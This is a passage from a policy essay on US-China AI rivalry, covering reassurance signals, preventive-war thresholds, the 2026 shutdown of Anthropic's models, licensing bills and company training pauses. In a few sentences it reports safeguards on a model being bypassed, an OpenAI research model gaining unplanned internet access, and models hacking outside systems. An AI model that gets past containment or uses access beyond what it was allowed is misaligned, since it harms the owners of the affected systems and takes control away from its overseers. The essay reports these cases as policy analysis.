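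Keeping the chips in a neutral country avoids some of these difficulties. Washington could still use them remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If Washington deposited money for a fixed period instead, an aggressive administration could wait for the refund and then attack. Washington might also try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on China, so Washington would have to strike both countries at once.

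The size of the penalty is a bigger problem. Chips that are valuable today might matter little to a country whose economy had grown enormously through AI. This is the power shift problem again, because the change that makes domination possible also makes the penalty less painful. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

One option is *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination impossible rather than expensive. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, even if the president ordered it. But developers do not yet know how to make models refuse reliably, and China would also need to check that nobody was hiding a model without the restriction.

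### How much doubt can a rival accept?

Even if a signal convinced China that the present American government was restrained, that government might change. This is the type shift problem, and Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. Let *c* be what China would lose in a preventive conflict, and *V* what it would lose if the United States dominated it.

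1. If China attacks now, it loses *c*.
2. If China waits, it loses *V* with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is *p* × *V*.
3. China therefore holds back only if *p* × *V* is no more than *c*, which means that *p* must be no more than *c*/*V*.

If *c* is 10 and *V* is 200, the limit is 5 percent. At 4 percent, China's expected loss from waiting is 8, less than the 10 it would lose in a conflict. At 6 percent, the expected loss is 12, so China attacks.

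Five percent is a strict limit for a country that can elect a new president every four years. The model covers only the period before the advantage arrives, but a Chinese planner would presumably worry about the years afterwards too. If an American lead lasted five presidential terms, even a 1 percent chance of an aggressive turn in each term would add up to almost 5 percent, and a 2 percent chance would add up to almost 10 percent.

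The limit also depends heavily on how bad a war would be. If fear of nuclear retaliation raised *c* to 100, China would accept a chance of up to 50 percent. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely even though the prize could be enormous.

Patell and Guest's main reply to the pessimistic result is that a rival would not be certain of so much. China might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States is on course to get one. Their formula leaves out this doubt, but it is easy to add. If *q* is the chance that the United States gains the advantage, the expected loss from waiting becomes *q* × *p* × *V*. With *c* at 10 and *V* at 200, the limits are:

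| Chance that the United States gains the advantage | Highest chance of an aggressive turn that China would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | Any |

China might also expect to catch up after a few years, which would make *V* smaller and the limit even looser. So Washington might need to do much less than the basic model implies.

The reply is persuasive for now, but it relies on doubt that AI will give the United States an advantage, and progress in AI could erode that doubt. Suppose China thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States will turn aggressive. It would wait while it put the chance of an American advantage below 50 percent, then reconsider when an impressive new model raised that estimate. Washington would have to strengthen its reassurances as American companies' models improved, although it would be most tempted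 not to at that point.

The model also lets the rival only wait or attack. A real government can build more data centres of its own, which costs far less than a war. If matching the American build-out would cost China 2 units and protect it just as well as an attack, the limit would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. Reassurance that is good enough to prevent a war could therefore still fail to prevent a race to build data centres.

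### A government speaking for companies

In the model, one state makes the promise, bears the penalty for breaking it and decides whether to dominate its rival. In practice, the US government and the companies divide these roles. If the government placed Microsoft's chips in a neutral country and then broke its promise, Microsoft's shareholders would lose the chips unless the government compensated them. Their loss is less likely to deter a president than one the government would bear itself.

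Patell and Guest focus on the government anyway, partly because the armed forces would carry out any domination and partly because the government might grow closer to the companies in future. Rivals might also believe the government and the companies have close ties when they don't, as the PLA's reaction to AlphaGo suggests. In that case, the companies' independence wouldn't reassure them until Washington found a way to prove it.

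One way to adapt the model is to split the risk into two parts, because an American government could dominate China with commercial compute only if it turned aggressive and also gained control of the companies' machines. If there is a 10 percent chance that it turns aggressive, and a 50 percent chance that it could then gain control of the machines, the combined chance is 5 percent, just within the original limit.

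A promise of restraint is meant to lower the 10 percent. A government that says the companies are private is instead trying to lower the even chance that it would get the machines in a war, which works only if the companies could refuse. Because of the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon's chance of getting them is probably well above even. Beijing would find this argument even harder to make, because it has more power over its companies.

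Companies can also send signals. CSET notes that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and that their interests may differ from those of their home country. One of its case studies covers how companies develop and release large language models. Anthropic, for instance, used its first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 instead of selling it. Because this gave up possible revenue, it was decent evidence of Anthropic's priorities at the time, but it was not evidence of the US government's priorities.

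CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that companies may also think about costs differently from governments. They may also send signals without meaning to. Anthropic was presumably not trying to reassure Beijing when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but the refusal was better evidence of independence than any official statement because it cost the company government business.

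The Pentagon's reaction then suggested the opposite. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the laws he might have relied on did not authorise such a broad ban and were meant for threats from foreign adversaries. She wrote in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that trust in the industry's freedom from government influence is critical for a country that wants its private companies to lead the world.

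OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards and said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy points out that OpenAI had no other way to enforce them, and that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to end its contract.

In a June national security directive, the government went beyond the case of Anthropic and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Any dissatisfied customer might end a contract, and doing so doesn't force a company to supply anything. But it discourages companies from insisting on limits that might reassure a rival.

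CSET thinks governments and companies can send a powerful signal when their words match their actions. Anthropic's refusal would have been much more convincing to foreign observers if the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else.

Companies' foreign customers offer a little more reassurance. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* calls Washington's control over AI developers "indirect and incomplete" and stresses that their growth depends on adoption around the world. A German bank might leave an American cloud provider if the Pentagon took over the machines the bank was using. The threat of losing such business exists even if nobody announces it, and it would matter to a president who cared about exports, though perhaps not to one who had already decided to dominate China.

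### Two legal models

International lawyers generally hold that a state is not responsible for what private people do, with some exceptions. The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts often cite although it is not a treaty. Under it, a state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations.

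Three of its articles cover the ways in which a company's conduct is most likely to become the state's:

- Under Article 5, the law has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority, and the company is using that power. A private firm that runs a prison might be an example.
- Under Article 8, the company is acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own.

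The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for holding a state responsible for the conduct of a group it supports. In 1986 it ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' conduct in general, despite heavy subsidies. The United States would have been responsible for the contras' violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

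By that standard, fast permits and tax relief would not make Stargate an act of the United States, and a state shareholding would not be enough to make every China Mobile data centre an act of China. The case for attribution would be much stronger if Chinese officials told a company to build a particular centre and specified which chips to install, because the legal test depends more on state direction than on ownership.

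Adoption depends on what leaders say and do afterwards. In 1980 the same court found that Iran's leaders had turned the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran into an act of the state by approving it and deciding to prolong it. Trump took credit for organising Stargate, but praising a company's investment is different from declaring it the government's own, so Article 11 probably would not cover it. A foreign government need not draw that distinction, and may treat Trump's claim of credit as an admission.

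The articles apply only by analogy, because they concern wrongful acts and no general rule of international law forbids building a data centre. They also concern what a state has already done. If a defence ministry might take control of 60,000 commercial chips next year, a rival may already be worried, but there is not yet any act to attribute to the state.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private organisations carry them out. It also requires the state to authorise and continually supervise private activities. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to restrict space activities to governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies to take part.

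China has used this rule against an American company. In December 2021 it complained to the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid satellites from SpaceX's Starlink internet service, and it pointed to states' responsibility for private activities. The United States replied that it had not found a significant risk of collision. It did not tell China to take the matter up with SpaceX.

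A similar rule for AI would make each government answerable for large data centres on its territory. Washington could no longer disclaim them as private, and Beijing could take its complaints to the US government. Officials would also have to know much more about what the companies were doing, which might be useful in itself.

But a government's responsibility for the machines would not show that they were harmless. In October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a Russian diplomat warned that commercial satellites used for military purposes could become legitimate targets. Russia knew from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty which government was answerable for the satellites, but the treaty could not stop an army from using them. A government that supervises its companies closely enough to answer for them will also find it harder to claim that it has no control over them.

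### What the two governments say they want

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. An order Trump signed that January had already made sustaining such dominance official policy. This language makes it much harder for a diplomat to present the build-out as private business.

The officials may have meant something closer to market leadership. Transformer reports that the plan aims for dominance through wide adoption of American technology. David Sacks said winning meant a world that runs on American technology and not China's. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. People who think AGI is far off are unlikely to be planning to use it to subjugate China soon.

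A Chinese reader could still draw a more worrying conclusion from the same plan because, as Xiao notes, it also calls for more AI in the armed forces to maintain American military superiority. "Dominance" can mean either selling the most software or having the strongest army, so a rival can't tell from the word which aim the data centres serve.

Washington's use of the word "dominance" is weak evidence of a plan to dominate China, since a restrained government might also use it because voters like to hear that their country is winning. The word does more to undermine the claim that the build-out is private, because Washington cannot easily present the companies' success as a national goal at home and then tell Beijing that the companies are unconnected to that goal.

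China's statements sound gentler. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using AI to threaten other states' sovereignty. If Beijing kept to both, the United States would have little to fear from China's data centres.

However, an aggressive Chinese government would also have had good reason to publish these documents. They open no data centre to inspection and set no penalty for violations. They also make demands of the United States, so they partly serve to criticise a rival. Documents that tell Chinese officials what to do with AI are better evidence. Transformer cites a People's Daily article in which the NDRC compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A planner interested in growth would talk that way, though the NDRC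 surely knew that foreigners also read the newspaper.

People give some weight even to statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. In Quek's sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of participants who read about a threat with no sunk cost still found it credible. Hostile words may also deserve a little more weight than friendly ones, because frightening a rival can harm the speaker's own interests, which promising peace rarely does. Beijing may therefore take American talk of "dominance" more seriously than Washington takes China's promises, even if both governments chose their words mainly for effect.

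Trump and Xi could have offered each other something firmer when they discussed AI in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

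The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, each government can later deny what it promised, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise.

The reported agreement also concerns how armed forces make decisions, not who controls data centres. Either government could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still devote its companies' data centres to military work.

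The incident channel may be more useful. Patell and Guest think that regular contact can renew reassurances as leaders and their aims change, although talk alone would not be enough. If a large American cloud provider suddenly ran short of computing time, Beijing could ask why before assuming that the Pentagon had taken the machines. To answer convincingly, American officials would need to know what was happening inside a private company and be willing to tell Beijing.

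## Whether a government can restrain private build-out

A government that cannot convince a rival with words might try to slow its own companies down. It could control which models they train, release or sell, or how many data centres they build. Companies could still build data centres if they were barred from releasing a model, and could still train models on their existing chips if they were denied building permits. A foreign planner who fears a breakthrough next month will care mostly about models, while one planning for the 2030s has more reason to watch construction.

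### How Washington switched off two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

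Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks said the flaw could give someone a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

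The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Its authority to do so is doubtful, because American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on an American company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such remote access.

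The department lifted the controls on 1 July, after nineteen days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

OpenAI held back a model without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, developers cannot treat such requests as voluntary. In early August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*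 which models the framework covered.

A Chinese planner would learn that Washington can, within hours, stop an American company from selling a model, even on disputed legal authority. The planner would learn much less about American restraint, because the order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using both models. Afterwards, approved American organisations had a powerful model that nobody in China could use, which would look more like hoarding than restraint. In a China Daily commentary, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics and saw in it "Washington's tightening grip on frontier AI technologies".

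The order also did not restrict construction, which the White House has continued to encourage. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety that he called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it. The same day, Trump said communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

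### What Congress might add

Three proposals in Congress would put restraint on models into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the differences:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
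| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a release |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can set limits |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. Its limits could apply to how fast a model's capabilities grow or to "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the draft comes closer than the other two proposals to restraining the build-out. A company that had used up its allowance for development could still build another data centre and rent the machines to customers. If a later administration relaxed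 the limit, the company could use those machines for development.

Another weakness is that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help the bills, though Trump could veto them.

### Towns that say no

Local people have done more than Washington to stop data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026), which counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. In the second quarter they blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double*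 (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion of halted investment.

These figures probably overstate the effect on the national total. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who loses one site may find another. Developers also cancel projects because they run short of money or electricity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by formal bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027.

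The numbers are consistent if something other than a ban, such as a lawsuit or a refused permit, stopped most of the blocked projects. Many bans may also cover places where nobody had planned to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments restricting data centres before developers propose any. New York has gone furthest, with a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres.

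Local opposition is fairly good evidence that the American build-out is not centrally directed, since a government mobilising for supremacy would presumably get around county zoning boards. But this opposition gives a rival no assurance of restraint, because Washington did not arrange it and cannot promise that it will last, and the president is trying to overcome it.

Some of the industry's allies blame China for US opposition to data centers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that experts find this far-fetched. Samm Sacks, the scholar who attended the Shanghai meeting, thinks Chinese state media are merely exploiting an argument Americans were already having.

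Washington could slow construction. It could stop offering federal land and faster environmental reviews, or Congress could withdraw the tax deduction for new servers. A rival would have little reason to fear these measures because they would make building more expensive without giving the government any control over the finished machines.

### Beijing's warnings against overbuilding

Chinese leaders have warned against overbuilding, but for economic reasons. In July 2025 Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive local investment in AI. The following month Zhang Kailin, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", as Fortune reported. Officials wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with electric vehicles, when companies built too many factories and the glut helped push down prices.

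Zhang wanted each province to develop the kind of AI that suited its resources and industries, but he did not ask the country to do less. The agency also promised more support for private companies. He didn't name data centres, although they were an obvious place to look for excess. A coordinated build-out with fewer empty data centres might even leave China stronger, so an American planner would be wrong to treat the warning as restraint towards the United States.

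Local governments do not seem to have held back much. China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, and small towns such as Shatian were still planning huge computing parks. This doesn't prove that localities ignored the warning, because projects that officials quietly dropped would not appear in the figures, and some of the growth was in the hubs that Beijing had chosen.

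Beijing also changed its instructions in April 2026, when it made computing a national infrastructure network. After that, a mayor who approved a data centre could reasonably claim to be following the latest policy.

The central government has more power to restrain companies than this record suggests. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help domestic chipmakers, which probably slowed some construction. Since 2023 it has also required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. An American planner can infer that Beijing can hold its companies back when it cares more about another goal, such as building a domestic chip industry or controlling information. But Beijing has yet to use that power to reassure Washington.

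### Companies that slow themselves down

In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that the company could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei called the delay very substantial. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

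The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a six-week delay might make a company lose its lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

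Lifland expects more from another Anthropic experiment, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Using its own model, the group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. It estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants required by law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

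OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company recounted in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A foreign government could not measure that for an unreleased model without the developer's help.

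Beijing has little reason to credit Washington with either pause, since the government ordered neither and a different chief executive could have decided otherwise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against stopping altogether, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese reader could conclude that Anthropic will slow down only as long as China stays behind.

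A company's pause in training also doesn't stop construction at the next site. During the pause, the company can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments.

### Disowning and restraining

A government that denies the build-out is its own project has to show that it doesn't control the companies, which makes it harder to show that it could keep a promise to restrain them. Evidence of control has the opposite effect. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 supported the claim that American AI companies are independent, but the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models in June, which suggested that Washington can hold such companies back.

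Even before the June order, Chinese observers had drawn different conclusions from the Pentagon dispute. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that the most common Chinese reading was that Washington and Silicon Valley were split. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes other commentators who thought that companies had strengthened the state's claim to control AI by presenting the technology as vital to national security. A rival can therefore find support for either reading in the same dispute.

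Whether Beijing would want Washington to have more control over AI companies depends on whom it fears. It might fear that the US government will turn aggressive and use the companies' machines, or that the companies will cause a disaster by themselves, for example by losing control of a model that then attacks Chinese networks. The second danger is plausible, since OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026.

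Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of the government turning aggressive and a 6 percent chance that companies will cause a disaster if nobody can stop them. The danger from the government is 10 percent multiplied by its chance of being able to take over the machines. The danger from the companies is 6 percent multiplied by the chance that the government cannot stop them. Adding the two gives a rough total:

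| Washington's chance of taking over the machines | Washington's chance of stopping the companies | Danger from the government | Danger from the companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 8% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

If Washington gains the power both to stop the companies and to use their machines, China is worse off, because it fears the government more than the companies. If the chance of a disaster caused by companies were 15 percent, the totals in the top two rows would be 14 and 11 percent, and China would be better off if Washington had more control. In either case, China is safest when Washington can stop the companies but cannot easily use their machines.

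A government could therefore disown the private build-out and still claim the power to restrain it, without quite contradicting itself. It could say that it can halt dangerous work at private data centres but cannot make them work for the state, just as a food inspector can close a restaurant but cannot make it cater for the army.

A government that can stop a company from selling a model can also use that power to direct the company. Anthropic got its models back only after promising to coordinate with the government on future ones. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. An administration could hint that it would approve a model faster if the company gave the Pentagon priority on its machines.

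### Would a licensing law help?

A law could make such pressure harder to apply. The Atlantic Council's analysis of the Fable 5 shutdown proposes several rules for emergency orders that suspend a model:

- The government publishes its criteria in advance.
- It sets out the broad, ongoing harm in a written finding.
- The finding reaches committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours.
- The order expires after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence.
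- The company can appeal.

A deadline and a right of appeal would give officials less time to bargain for unrelated favours. A foreign government could also read the rules and watch whether the courts enforced them. A judge overturning an order against a company the president disliked would be better evidence of limits on the government than any official's speech. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without existing statutory authority or a new law, so Congress would have to act anyway. American courts might also treat some AI output as protected speech, in which case a licensing law would need clear standards and prompt decisions for courts to uphold it.

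But a licensing law would leave the Defense Production Act in place, and the Pentagon could still use it to have its orders for computing time filled first. To keep the two powers apart, Congress would also have to restrict that use of the act. It would probably be reluctant to limit the armed forces in order to reassure China. And because the current bills license models, a rival could not use them to predict how many data centres American companies will have in five years.

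A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, but no company would lose its lead by waiting if the limits bound all of them alike. Equal treatment would also make it harder for the government to use the rules as punishment. Rozenshtein notes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which made the order against Anthropic look selective.

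Limits on AI companies would reassure a rival only if they also applied to the government. If Congress stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from training models above some level but exempted the Pentagon and the Energy Department's laboratories, only the government could go further. China would then have more to fear, even if every company obeyed the law.

Foreign analysts could check limits on construction, such as a cap on the electricity that new AI data centres use, more easily than limits on models. Neither national government has attempted to limit construction in this way.

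### If both sides promised

Reciprocal commitments avoid some of the difficulty. Each government would accept responsibility for the data centres on its territory and promise to limit them if the other did the same, so neither would have to pretend that its companies were beyond its control. Each would still have to judge whether the other's limits were holding, which is hard, but it would no longer have to work out why Microsoft or Alibaba was building.

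The United States and China would struggle to agree on terms. China might reject a freeze at current spending levels because it would preserve the American lead of roughly six to one. An equal ceiling might bind only American companies, so the United States might reject that. The naval treaty of 1922 addressed a similar problem by giving the powers unequal quotas of battleships. But the navies were the shipyards' customers and could cancel their own orders, whereas the US government would have to stop companies from building things that other people want to buy.

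Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to approach China. Amodei wants coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips, so Beijing would have to cooperate with a country that was still trying to hold it back. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would allow without a deal. A pause imposed by Congress would be a much stronger signal than Anthropic's six weeks, but China could use the time to catch up and then decline to negotiate.

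Beijing could probably restrain its largest companies more easily than Washington could restrain its own, but it might have more trouble restraining towns and provinces. If local officials kept building after Xi warned them about waste, an American negotiator would want to know why a treaty would stop them.

### The cost of stopping a boom

Restraining construction would also cost the economy much more than restraining models. The four biggest American spenders will invest about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase of about 1 percent of the country's $31 trillion GDP. Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, so if the government held the companies at their 2026 total of about $730 billion, that contribution to growth would disappear in 2027. If it stopped them altogether, the loss would exceed 2 percent of GDP. Both figures overstate the effect on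 American output, because many of the chips come from abroad and some of the data centres are in other countries. But they also leave out the spending that electricians and equipment makers would cut after losing work.

Investors would suffer sooner. Anthropic's leaked prospectus in September laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Those valuations depend on years of growth. China has the same problem on a smaller scale. Enthusiasm for AI helped drive a $1 trillion rally in Chinese shares in August 2025, and Fortune listed Cambricon, Lenovo and Huawei among the companies that a slowdown in data-centre construction would hurt.

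A government that accepted such losses would send a costly signal, and a rival should take it seriously. But the losses also make any government less likely to keep the promise for long, since voters and shareholders would press it to stop. However, a Transformer poll that Hashim and colleagues mention found that American voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, though they might feel differently once they had lost jobs or savings because of it.

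For the same reason, a rival can't learn much from a government's refusal to stop the build-out. Washington would let the boom continue whether it wanted to dominate China or only to avoid a recession. A mayor in Inner Mongolia who keeps approving data centres may be doing so for reasons unrelated to foreign policy.

Strict enough limits on models would eventually limit construction too. Anthropic needs revenue from its models to pay for the compute it has promised to rent. A nineteen-day shutdown did not stop it from growing. But if regulators regularly held new models back for many months, developers would earn less and lenders would become more cautious about funding the next data centre. Some companies would then cancel orders for chips and electricity, and foreign analysts could see those cancellations for themselves.
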